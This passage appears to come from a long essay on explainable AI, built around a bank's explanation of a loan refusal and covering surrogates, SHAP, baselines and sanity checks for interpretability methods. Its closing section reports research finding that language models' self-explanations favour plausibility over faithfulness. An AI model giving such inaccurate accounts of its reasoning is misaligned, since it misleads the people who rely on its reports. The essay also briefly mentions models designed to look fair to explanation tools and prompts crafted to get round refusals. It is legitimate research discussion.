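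Páez stresses that this tree differs from Boyle's law in what it represents. Boyle's law and the detailed theory of gases both represent gases, so evidence about gases can count for or against either. The tree instead represents the forest. If the forest has learned a spurious pattern from the patients' records, a faithful tree will contain the same pattern, and correcting the error in the tree would make it a worse surrogate for the forest.

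For this reason, Páez doesn't think that surrogates fit either of the usual kinds of idealisation. Scientists make Galilean idealisations when a problem is too hard to calculate, and hope to remove them as computers and mathematics improve. But if Bastani and colleagues kept adding detail to their tree until it matched the forest, it would become as hard to understand as the forest. An Aristotelian idealisation, which includes Strevens's minimalist kind, strips a problem down to its true causes. Páez argues that surrogates can't do this, because many different trees can approximate a model equally well while using different features, and there is no known truth to decide between them. His argument goes a little too far, since the forest is a fixed function and anyone with access to it can check which inputs change its output.

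Páez judges a surrogate by whether it helps people use the model successfully and predict how it would respond to different inputs. He requires that the surrogate approximate the model reasonably well and that researchers test it on users. The first condition matters because the imaginary highlighting tool described by Jacovi and Goldberg would pass a test of usefulness alone. Researchers often neglect the second. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 included a user study.

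His other examples support his case less well. In one, Jung and colleagues used 165,000 past cases to build a checklist for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only age and past failures to appear in court, yet it performed as well as random forests that used 64 features. But they fitted it directly to the cases, not to an opaque model. A judge can therefore use the checklist instead of a random forest, as Rudin recommends.

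Páez also suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide how to change their habits. In the tree, lower cholesterol combined with less smoking often moves a patient from high risk to low. A patient can learn from this what would change the forest's classification, but would need medical evidence to know what would prevent diabetes. Páez concedes that surrogates don't supply information about causes.

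### Do readers know where the explanation breaks down?

The comparison with physics is weakest here, because people who use the ideal gas law generally know that it fails at high pressure. Anna's letter gives missed payments as the main reason, with no margin of error or range. Sullivan argues that the gas law works partly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false, and that many people who receive explanations of AI systems have no comparable knowledge. Experts may not have it either. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or establishing where they held. A lender might also design a model to look fair under LIME, a kind of deception that physicists don't face when they study gases.

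Oh (2024) gives the fullest answer in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. He agrees that users need to know where and how an explanation departs from the truth. He argues that an explanation with stated limits and testable predictions has "bounded factivity", meaning that it is true within those limits. He adds that Rudin's own models are also simplifications. If people accept a simple model of borrowers that is only roughly right, he sees no reason in principle to reject a roughly right model of the bank's network.

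But the two cases differ for Anna. If the bank uses a points table, the table may be wrong about whether she would repay, but it shows exactly why the bank refused her. If the bank uses a network and a surrogate, the network may be wrong about whether she would repay, and the surrogate may also give the wrong reasons for the network's decision.

Oh's better argument is that people can examine an AI system far more systematically than a human mind. The bank could generate thousands of applications similar to Anna's, run them through both the network and the surrogate, and record how often the two agree and how quickly agreement falls as the applications become less like hers. It would then have a rough equivalent of the physicist's correction terms. So at least someone with full access to the model can obtain the knowledge that defenders require.

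Oh admits that he hasn't turned bounded factivity into measurable criteria, so it is unclear how much agreement would be enough. He also limits his defence to accessible models that scientists use for research, where specialists can test whatever an explanation suggests. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even there, a faithful explanation of a reliable model can't by itself establish how the phenomenon works. Anna can't access the network or run tests, so she depends on the bank to measure the surrogate's limits and tell her about them in terms she can use.

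## The case for testing explanations, and how exposing assumptions differs from persuading

Rudin wants the bank to replace its network, and the defenders of surrogates want it to measure and publish the surrogate's limits. A third position is that the bank should state the assumptions behind its explanation and test the explanation in a way that could show it to be false. Software such as LIME works out that "missed payments counted most" from a sample of altered applications, because nobody can read this off the network. The explanation is therefore an inference from limited evidence, like the result of an opinion poll, and can be wrong for similar reasons.

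### Explanations as statistical claims

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with then-standard methods. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. It had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so a few matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar weakness, since several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and declare three choices they usually leave unstated.

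They have to say which questions the explanation should answer. The bank might ask what the network would output for each of a thousand altered versions of Anna's application, such as one with €5,000 more income. They also have to say which explanations they will consider, for instance linear formulas with at most five inputs. Finally, they need a measure of error, such as the gap in percentage points between the formula's answer and the network's. The overall error of an explanation e is then

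L(e) = average over all questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the chosen measure of error. The best explanation is the allowed one with the smallest L. If the best linear formula is off by 2 points on average, the bank can send it to Anna with that figure attached. If it is off by 20 points, no formula of that kind describes the network well near Anna's application, and the bank should try another kind.

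The bank is free to make these choices, and they affect the answer. The best formula for questions about every applicant may differ from the best one for questions about people like Anna, and according to the paper, a network has no single correct explanation. But once the bank has made all three choices, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the smallest error.

Several explanations may tie for the smallest error. The paper shows this with a tiny network, which could be one that a lender uses to screen applicants. Its input X is 1 if an applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the network refuses the applicant if either unit is 1. A researcher tests whether one part of the network produces the refusals by setting the other units to 0 and checking whether the decisions change. If either A or B is set to 0, the decisions stay the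 same for every applicant, because the other unit still copies X. The explanations "A produces the refusals", "B produces the refusals" and "A and B together produce the refusals" therefore all have zero error.

More applicants wouldn't break this tie, and neither would a preference for simple explanations, because A and B are exactly alike. The researcher needs to intervene on the network. She takes an applicant with no missed payments and sets A to 1 by hand. The network now refuses the applicant, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts that it will accept. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the one that mentions both. This was easy because she knew which units to change. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate rival explanations is an unsolved problem, and until it is solved, the paper recommends reporting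 all the tied explanations.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 7,561 analyses of one model on one task, which differ only in choices that a researcher could defend. The evidence pointed to a widely distributed set of components in the network's early layers in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, and to a sparse set in the late layers in 28.5 per cent. Two analyses picked at random gave different results 73 per cent of the time. A researcher who ran and published only one of them would have had a clear finding and no sign that it depended on her choices.

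### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a precise estimate may not support a study's headline claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of language models that refuse harmful requests. A probe may predict refusals from one layer's activations even if that layer doesn't produce them, since something earlier in the network could affect both. If a researcher changes the activations and the model refuses more often, she has shown that her change increases refusals on the prompts she tested, but not that she has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the change will work on new prompts designed to get round it.

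A test of an explanation must be able to distinguish it from rival explanations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form for a doctor. In its training texts, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may respond to the profession, in which case the model is biased, or to the person's sex, in which case the model is only applying Spanish grammar. Both explanations fit the training texts equally well, so only sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs can show which is correct.

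Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable and reproducible, and to predict new behaviour. They think many current explanations of network internals don't meet these standards. Changing a supposed feature often alters several behaviours at once, and the same change can affect similar inputs differently.

### Watson's demand for error rates

As Oh argued, the bank can examine its network far more systematically than anyone could examine a human mind. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, notes the same advantage but complains that hardly anyone uses it to test explanations. The most popular software didn't test the effects it reported or estimate its uncertainty, and he called the exceptions "conspicuously, scandalously few".

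Watson takes his standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. She argues that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Applying this standard requires knowing two error rates: how often a method reports an effect that isn't there, and how often it misses one that is. The first rate matters even when it is small. If a method wrongly flags an irrelevant entry 5 per cent of the time, and the bank's form has 30 irrelevant entries, the method will flag one or two of them in a typical letter. Without the error rate, Anna can't tell these entries from the ones that mattered.

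Watson's clearest example concerns the size of the neighbourhood that LIME and similar tools examine. He borrows a figure from Wachter and colleagues in which a feature gets a positive, a negative or a zero weight for the same prediction, depending on how far from the applicant the software looks. A simple curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's output near an applicant follows f(x) = x³ − x, with the applicant at x = 0, and the software draws a straight line between the curve's values at −h and h. The line's slope is

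[f(h) − f(−h)] / 2h = h² − 1

For the same model and applicant, the slope is −0.75 with h = 0.5, which makes the feature seem to lower the output. The slope is zero with h = 1 and +3 with h = 2.

Statisticians usually report a standard error with each weight, and the bank could estimate one by repeating the fit on resampled data. But this would show only how uncertain the weight is for one choice of h. Watson would also have the software calculate the weight over a range of distances and show how it changes. If it varies widely, the bank should treat the linear explanation with caution or drop it. These checks take computing time, and speed is one of the main attractions of the popular tools.

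Error rates could also help auditors. If race and postcode are closely correlated, a lender that uses race could pass its model off as one that uses postcode. An accurate estimate of uncertainty would show that the evidence barely distinguishes the two, which would give an auditor a reason to look further. Watson accepts that testing can't by itself stop a lender from discriminating.

He also questions the promise that explanations will make people trust models. The bank's network has a record of accuracy on past borrowers, but the explanation usually has none, so Anna is being asked to trust the network because of something less well tested. Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, is a partial exception. It produces a rule such as "the network refuses anyone with two missed payments and more than €10,000 of debt". The software looks for a rule that holds for at least a set share of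 similar applications, say 95 per cent, and covers as many applications as possible. The bank can check the rule's error rate, although Watson notes that the guarantees behind methods of this kind often depend on convenient assumptions.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Researchers who don't test an explanation against the model often test it on people instead, which can push them towards explanations that persuade. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit their readers. A persuasive explanation might be shorter, for example, or fit what its readers already believe. It needn't be dishonest, since even simplifying a decision tree so that people can read it counts as persuasion.

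People may not notice how much faithfulness an explanation has lost, because they tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. A loan officer who thinks young borrowers are unreliable may prefer an explanation that mentions age, even if the network ignores age. If researchers publish the methods that score best with users, and others build on those methods, explanations can drift towards users' prejudices without anyone intending it.

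Herman suggests two ways to keep control of this. One is to separate the steps. Researchers first fit the fullest description they can, perhaps a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then cut it to 10 levels for human readers. They can check the full tree against the model without a user study, and they can measure what the cut removed. The other is to write the reader's expectations into the quantity that the software minimises, by adding the term

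C × Σ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

For each case xᵢ, y_user is the prediction the reader expects and y_expl is the one the explanation gives. C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly the reader trusts her own judgement over the explanation. A larger C moves the explanation closer to what she already thinks. The formula makes this concession to the reader explicit, but Herman admits that finding out what people expect is expensive and that the result will be incomplete.

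Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, treat plausibility as an aim of the person or system giving an explanation rather than a quality of the explanation. People explain things to teach, assign blame, check what someone has understood, or justify themselves. The bank may want to justify its refusal, but Anna wants to know how the bank reached it. If the network made a mistake, an explanation designed to convince her makes an innocent error look more like a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical matter as well as a technical one.

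They also think that faithfulness, as researchers usually define it, isn't enough. People who see part of a decision process fill in the intentions behind it, which psychologists call social attribution. Some text classifiers have two components, a selector that highlights a few words and a predictor that receives only those words. The highlights are faithful in the sense that the predictor had no other input. But training doesn't guarantee that the selector picks out informative words and the predictor then uses them to decide, as readers naturally assume.

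In their example, a reviewer is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews and that people highlight words like "disappointed". It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which then predicts that the review is negative. The reader sees a reasonable highlight and never learns about the prejudice.

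The example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also ran an experiment in which a separate classifier guessed each system's decisions about film reviews from only the positions of the highlighted words. It was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another, where chance was 50. The highlights therefore contained information that no reader would think to look for, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

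The proposed remedy is to change the order, so that the model first makes its decision from the full text. The selector then picks out some words, and the system checks whether the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The highlight now supports a more modest claim, that these words are enough to produce the decision, and the check can disprove it.

### The case for persuasion

*Rhetorical XAI* (Liu, Su and Lease, 2025) takes the opposite view of appeals to the reader. It argues that explanations should cover why an AI system deserves to be used as well as how it works. A hospital doctor deciding whether to use a diagnostic tool, for example, may care less about its calculations than about whether it will help her patients. The paper organises the means of explanation by Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: to reasoning, to the credibility of the source, and to emotion.

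They argue that no explanation is effective in itself, because its effect depends on who gives it, who receives it and what is at stake. They compare two studies of explanations that work by showing people similar past cases. In one, set in criminal justice, people judged these explanations less fair than other kinds. In the other, which used tasks such as predicting incomes, they helped people rely on the model appropriately.

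Their most persuasive point is that a designer can't avoid influencing readers, because every chart has colours and every sentence has a tone. In one study they cite, the red in LIME and SHAP charts upset people in a medical setting, where red suggests danger, although the designers hadn't intended this. Emotion can also make readers more careful. For example, a warning that the system makes mistakes can slow them down and get them to look at the explanation properly.

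Liu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive techniques can be misused. A system might recommend a drug by citing its recovery rates and leave out the nausea. A university might put a badge saying "Certified by Admissions Experts" on an algorithm that no expert has examined, and a finance app might reward customers with a cheerful thumbs-up for following its advice. They consider such techniques neither good nor bad in themselves and leave the design of safeguards to later work. The first two examples are wrong because readers lack the information they would need to object. An explanation can be friendly, well presented and even moving without that fault. It is therefore more useful to distinguish exposing assumptions from persuading by whether a reader can find out where the explanation might be wrong than by style.

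In the talk *The Rhetoric of Machine Learning*, Williamson (2024), an engineer at the University of Tübingen, goes further and treats the whole field as rhetoric, meaning argument intended to persuade. The field denies that it is rhetoric and presents its results as if they came from the data alone. Every argument starts from something the speaker has chosen not to question, and in machine learning that is usually the data. Much of the mathematics assumes that the data were drawn independently from some probability distribution, but often they are whatever somebody had available. Williamson mentions a Facebook survey about vaccination whose 250,000 responses were only as informative as a random sample of 10 people. The bank has a version of this problem, because its repayment records cover only the people it agreed to lend to.

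Williamson thinks a persuasive story is sound only if it has warrants, or reasons to accept each step. He wants warrants for the whole chain of reasoning, including where the data came from, who chose the categories, and why a pattern in a group should apply to one person. He also wants machine learning to leave room for disagreement. He starts from rhetoric but asks for much the same disclosures as the dead-salmon paper, which starts from statistics.

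### How a missing baseline hides an assumption

A feature attribution always compares the applicant with something, which researchers call the baseline. Suppose the bank's model had a single input x, the number of years in the current job, and gave f(x) = 2x points. An applicant has been in her job for one year, so x = 1 and she scores 2 points. With only one input, the whole difference between her score and the baseline's belongs to that input:

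attribution = f(1) − f(baseline)

| Baseline | Calculation | Attribution | What a chart would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2 − 0 | +2 | One year in the job helped her |
| 1 year | 2 − 2 | 0 | It made no difference |
| 2 years | 2 − 4 | −2 | It counted against her |

All three attributions are correct. A chart that shows only a red bar marked −2 leaves out the assumed baseline that makes the value negative. The applicant may conclude that staying longer in her job would hurt her, but in this model each extra year adds 2 points, whatever the baseline.

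The usual arithmetic check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the attribution in each row of the table correctly equals the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. Anna's SHAP scores passed the same check, but only with the average applicant as the baseline, where they added up to −0.40. If the baseline had been someone who had just qualified at 0.70, they would have added up to −0.30. That comparison might be more useful to Anna, since she wants to know why she didn't qualify.

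The baseline is often just a default. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, found that the choice of baseline significantly alters attributions for tabular data, yet they frequently saw people use a baseline with every input set to zero. On a loan form, this can mean comparing Anna with an applicant whose age is zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the baseline. Some researchers avoid awkward signs by showing only the size of each attribution, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes as common practice. In the example above, this would give +2 and −2 identical bars.

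Tests of explanations can also depend on the choice of baseline. Some tests delete the inputs that an attribution ranks highest, which means replacing them with baseline values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on such tests depends heavily on the baseline used. A company could therefore report a good score that depends on a baseline it hasn't disclosed.

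Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Besides the baseline, a method may need a definition of an absent input, a route between the baseline and the real input, a rule for which altered inputs count as nearby, or a rule for passing scores back through the network's layers. They want researchers to report these choices along with the scores.

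### What an explanation must state

An explanation of a decision exposes its assumptions if it states:

- its purpose, which critics have also demanded of simulation models, and whether it describes the model or the world;
- the questions it answers, including the baseline and the range of cases it covers;
- the kinds of explanation that the software could have produced, and the settings that someone chose;
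- how large its error is on cases like the reader's, and how the company measured it;
- how far it changes under other defensible choices, and which rival explanations fit equally well;
- which tests could have shown it to be false, including any null comparison, which runs the same method on a system known to lack the mechanism;
- what the company cut or reworded to make it easier to read.

The bank could give all this to an auditor, but Anna doesn't need all of it in her letter. The bank could write to her: "Compared with our average applicant, your missed payments lowered the model's estimate of your chance of repaying by 25 percentage points, and your income lowered it by 15. These figures describe our model and would change if we compared you with someone else."

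A researcher can state her assumptions openly and still choose bad ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't stop her from choosing the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error so that her preferred explanation scores best. Asking fewer questions can never reduce the number of rivals that fit perfectly, but she can exclude those rivals by leaving them off the list of allowed explanations. Readers can discover the omission only if she publishes the list and they read it.

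The statements may also be false, and Anna can't check them without access to the network. If two explanations fit equally well, disclosing the tie doesn't show which one is right. Disclosure also doesn't ensure that anyone understands what is disclosed, a question that the dead-salmon paper leaves outside its framework. And the network may still be wrong about borrowers, however well the bank has tested its explanation.

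## Whether a convincing explanation reflects the model

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a steady job (x₁ = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether somebody will guarantee the loan (x₂ = 1 if so, 0 if not). One model multiplies the two values, f = x₁x₂, so an applicant needs both a job and a guarantor to score above 0. Another model gives half a point for each, g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Both models give 1 to an applicant who has a job and a guarantor.

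If the baseline is an applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor, her Shapley scores are also the same under both models. In f, the job adds 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added after the guarantor, which averages to 0.5. In g, it adds 0.5 in either order. The guarantor also gets 0.5 in both models.

| | f = x₁x₂ | g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a job and a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
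| Shapley scores (job, guarantor) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Output with a job but no guarantor | 0 | 0.5 |

If the guarantor withdraws, the output for her falls to 0 under f but only to 0.5 under g. The scores were correct for both models and added up to 1, as they should, but she could not have used them to work out how losing her guarantor would change the output.

### How Shapley scores divide up interactions

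The two models differ because f contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out exactly what Shapley scores do with interactions. They write a model's output for one person as a sum of parts. There is a part for the average, a part for each input alone, a part for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a part that involves all d inputs. The score for input i is then

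φᵢ = its own part + ½ × (its pairs) + ⅓ × (its triples) + … + 1/d × (the part shared by all d inputs)

The method therefore splits each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it. In Anna's case, income alone lowered the prediction by 0.10 and missed payments alone lowered it by 0.20. These add up to 0.30, but her prediction was 0.40 below the average, so the remaining 0.10 comes from the combination. Half of it goes to each input, which gives the −0.15 and −0.25 in her letter. Her letter would have been the same if the model had no interaction, and income alone lowered the prediction by 0.15 and missed payments alone by 0.25. An input that the model uses can even get a score of zero, if it takes part in several interactions that cancel out.

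Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that if a model has no interactions, SHAP recovers the effect of each input exactly, even if the effect is a complicated curve. The version of SHAP that fills empty slots without regard to what is known about the applicant needs no further condition, but the version that fills them from similar applicants also needs the inputs to be statistically independent. However, a model without interactions is an additive model, which Rudin already counts as interpretable, and anyone with access to it can plot the curves directly. Jessica Hullman heard von Luxburg make a similar point in a talk, that researchers can guarantee good explanations in simple cases, where people hardly need them, but the guarantees are of little use for deep networks with many inputs.

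An explanation could list the interactions separately, and Bordt and von Luxburg provide a method for this. For a model with 30 inputs, including every pair would add 435 numbers, and including every combination would take more than a billion. Interactions among many inputs are also hard to measure. In a test on an artificial function, the method estimated a three-way interaction precisely. It also detected a seven-way interaction, but a precise estimate would have needed an impractical number of samples.

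Some models with many interactions are still easy to explain in another way. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority outcome among the most similar past cases, had very complex interactions in experiments, but its owner could explain a decision by showing those cases.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the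 case being explained.

Suppose Anna wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her output, and tries to tell from her income score. Sensitivity is the probability that she answers correctly when the truth is yes, and specificity is the probability that she answers correctly when the truth is no. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case for each over all the models that the bank might be using, and prove that

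sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing already achieves this. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering yes gives 1 + 0.

For example, if income is a model's only input, completeness requires income's score to equal Anna's output minus the average output, which is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. Two models that both output 0.40 for Anna and average 0.80 therefore give the same score, even if a small pay rise would raise her output in one and lower it in the other. Conversely, two models with identical outputs for everyone whose income is near Anna's can give her different scores, because the average depends almost entirely on people with very different incomes.

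The theorem applies only if the input can be varied around Anna's value, the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about, and the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave one way near her value and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. If Anna asks only about a very small change, the gradient gives the right answer for any smooth model, though SHAP and integrated gradients still may not.

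Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that SHAP's scores are useless for the particular network a bank has trained. For a family of very simple curves, with conditions on the baseline, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 cases per dataset, they raised and lowered inputs by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted how the networks responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

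They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Suppose a bank wants to know whether changing an input by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the input, then by their formula five runs will detect more than 90 per cent of real effects, with no false alarms. For ten inputs changed together, the same accuracy takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a question the bank cares about, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

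*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result. Bilodeau and colleagues rely on models that can be complicated, while *Sum-of-Parts* shows that attributions fail even on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones. Anna's whole payment history, for example, might get one score.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

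An explanation is poor evidence that a model has a mechanism if the method that produced it does equally well on a system known to lack that mechanism.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues pioneered this test for image classifiers. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They also trained networks on images with random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. A network trained on randomly labelled handwritten digits could do no better than guess, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for an image of a zero. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, which picks out the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model.

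Seven years later, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several randomised copies of each. They trained an autoencoder on each original model and each copy, then took 100 of its patterns at random. A second language model wrote a description of each pattern from examples of text that activated it. It then had to use only the description to identify which marked words in other examples activated the pattern.

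For the larger models, descriptions of patterns from random networks scored about as well as descriptions of patterns from trained ones. The difference in scores was greater for small models. The test could detect a complete lack of structure, because scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word.

One likely reason is that a random network still preserves some of the structure of the text. A pattern that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and even an untrained network can react differently to "Tuesday" and "spoon". Patterns in the random networks tended to respond to one word or very few. Patterns in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the usual score did not reflect this difference.

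Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In each version, either its dictionary of patterns or the weights that decide which text activates each pattern stayed at or near random starting values, while the rest learned normally. They ran these autoencoders on real language models and compared them with fully trained ones:

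| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the activations it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions match the patterns | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single patterns match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely it can edit the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers also generated artificial activations from 3,200 patterns they had chosen, so they knew which patterns the autoencoders should find. One popular type of autoencoder reproduced the activations fairly well but recovered only 3 of the patterns, while another type recovered 99.9 per cent. When some patterns were much more common than others, as happens in practice, the better type recovered only 43 per cent and the other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

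The comparison shows that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the patterns the model uses. It doesn't show that trained dictionaries are arbitrary, because the partly random autoencoders could still learn a good deal.

### Film reviews and lists of properties

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, although the network had learned nothing about films or language.

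Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but not the probe's success. An appendix therefore compares trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. It measures significance as

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none beat the random copies by a statistically significant margin. Probes on the later layers came closer.

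The same appendix reports two results that are more favourable to the trained models. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT's middle layers than on those of the random copies. Another test used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the numbers that represent each word at the input already explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing these numbers through random layers reduced the figure to about 38 per cent, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random layers. The trained model had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

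In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested a popular method for finding out what information BERT encodes about concepts. Researchers take lists of properties that people associate with a concept, such as "has fur" for a dog, and try to predict them from BERT's representation of the word. On one list, which was so sparse that the highest possible score was 0.27, the predictions scored 0.25. When the team shuffled the properties, the score was still 0.10.

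They describe the shuffled scores as "nearly the same" as the originals, but the shuffled score was less than half the original on all three lists. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that part of an apparently good score comes from the structure of the list. When they also replaced each concept's category with a random one, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But a category is one property among many, so a small drop may be all we should expect.

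Tests of explanations need null comparisons too. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, examined a common test that hides the pixels an explanation ranks highest and gives the explanation a better score the faster the classifier's accuracy falls. A random ranking scored better than the ranking from Grad-CAM, an established saliency method.

Wang and Wang also examined a test that gives an explanation a high score if it points at the object in the picture. They used a linear model of handwritten digits, because the contribution of each pixel in such a model can be calculated exactly. They then changed the model so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The model's decisions stayed the same, with an accuracy of 79.51 per cent, and the explanation correctly showed that the corner pixel now contributed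 most. Because the corner is not part of the digit, the explanation's score on the test fell from 100 per cent to zero. The test was measuring plausibility, so it lowered the score of an explanation that was faithful to the model.

### What a failed null comparison rules out

Defenders of these methods can reply that failing a null comparison rules out only one use of a method. Adebayo and colleagues similarly conclude that methods which fail their tests are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or its training data, such as finding a fault in the model. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They suggest that an autoencoder trained on a random network may describe it accurately, because even a random network performs a simple computation on its input.

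A method can also fail because the test images make failure too easy. If a photograph shows a single object in the middle, any reasonable map will highlight the middle. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Yona and colleagues changed the images to combine several objects or parts of objects, so that a map had to pick out the right one. Some methods that had failed the original test passed this one.

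The probe on random BERT could also be used as a filter for negative reviews if it were accurate enough. But its accuracy wouldn't be evidence that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment.

The reply is sound, but it is little help to a bank writing to Anna. The bank's letter says that certain entries lowered her score in this particular model. If the bank's method would have produced the same letter from a random network, the letter gives her no evidence that those entries did so.

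### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure that researchers often lump together.

**Estimation error** means that the explanation depends on chance, for example because of which cases the researcher sampled or because she ran many tests and reported the ones that succeeded. More data and standard statistical corrections reduce it.

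**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For the job-and-guarantor model f, the best linear formula is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it is off by 0.25 for every possible applicant. More data won't help, because no linear formula can represent the interaction.

**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with units A and B in the paper's tiny network. The paper treats this as the deepest problem because even a perfect measurement can't distinguish between them. When too many explanations are possible, as often happens with probes and attributions, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. Redundant units like A and B require interventions instead.

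A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when a researcher measures one thing but reports another, for instance by treating a probe's success at decoding information from a network as proof that the network uses it. Researchers can catch many of these mistakes with null comparisons.

The random BERT test combined estimation error with a mismatch. Anna's Shapley scores have a different problem. The bank can calculate them without error, but models that would respond differently if she changed something could still give her the same scores.

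### Self-explanations and reasoning traces

A language model can fluently explain its own answer, but its training does not ensure that the explanation is faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that developers' methods favour plausibility. Models are rewarded for explanations that sound right, first when they learn from vast amounts of human writing, which includes many explanations, and then when they learn from people's ratings of their responses.

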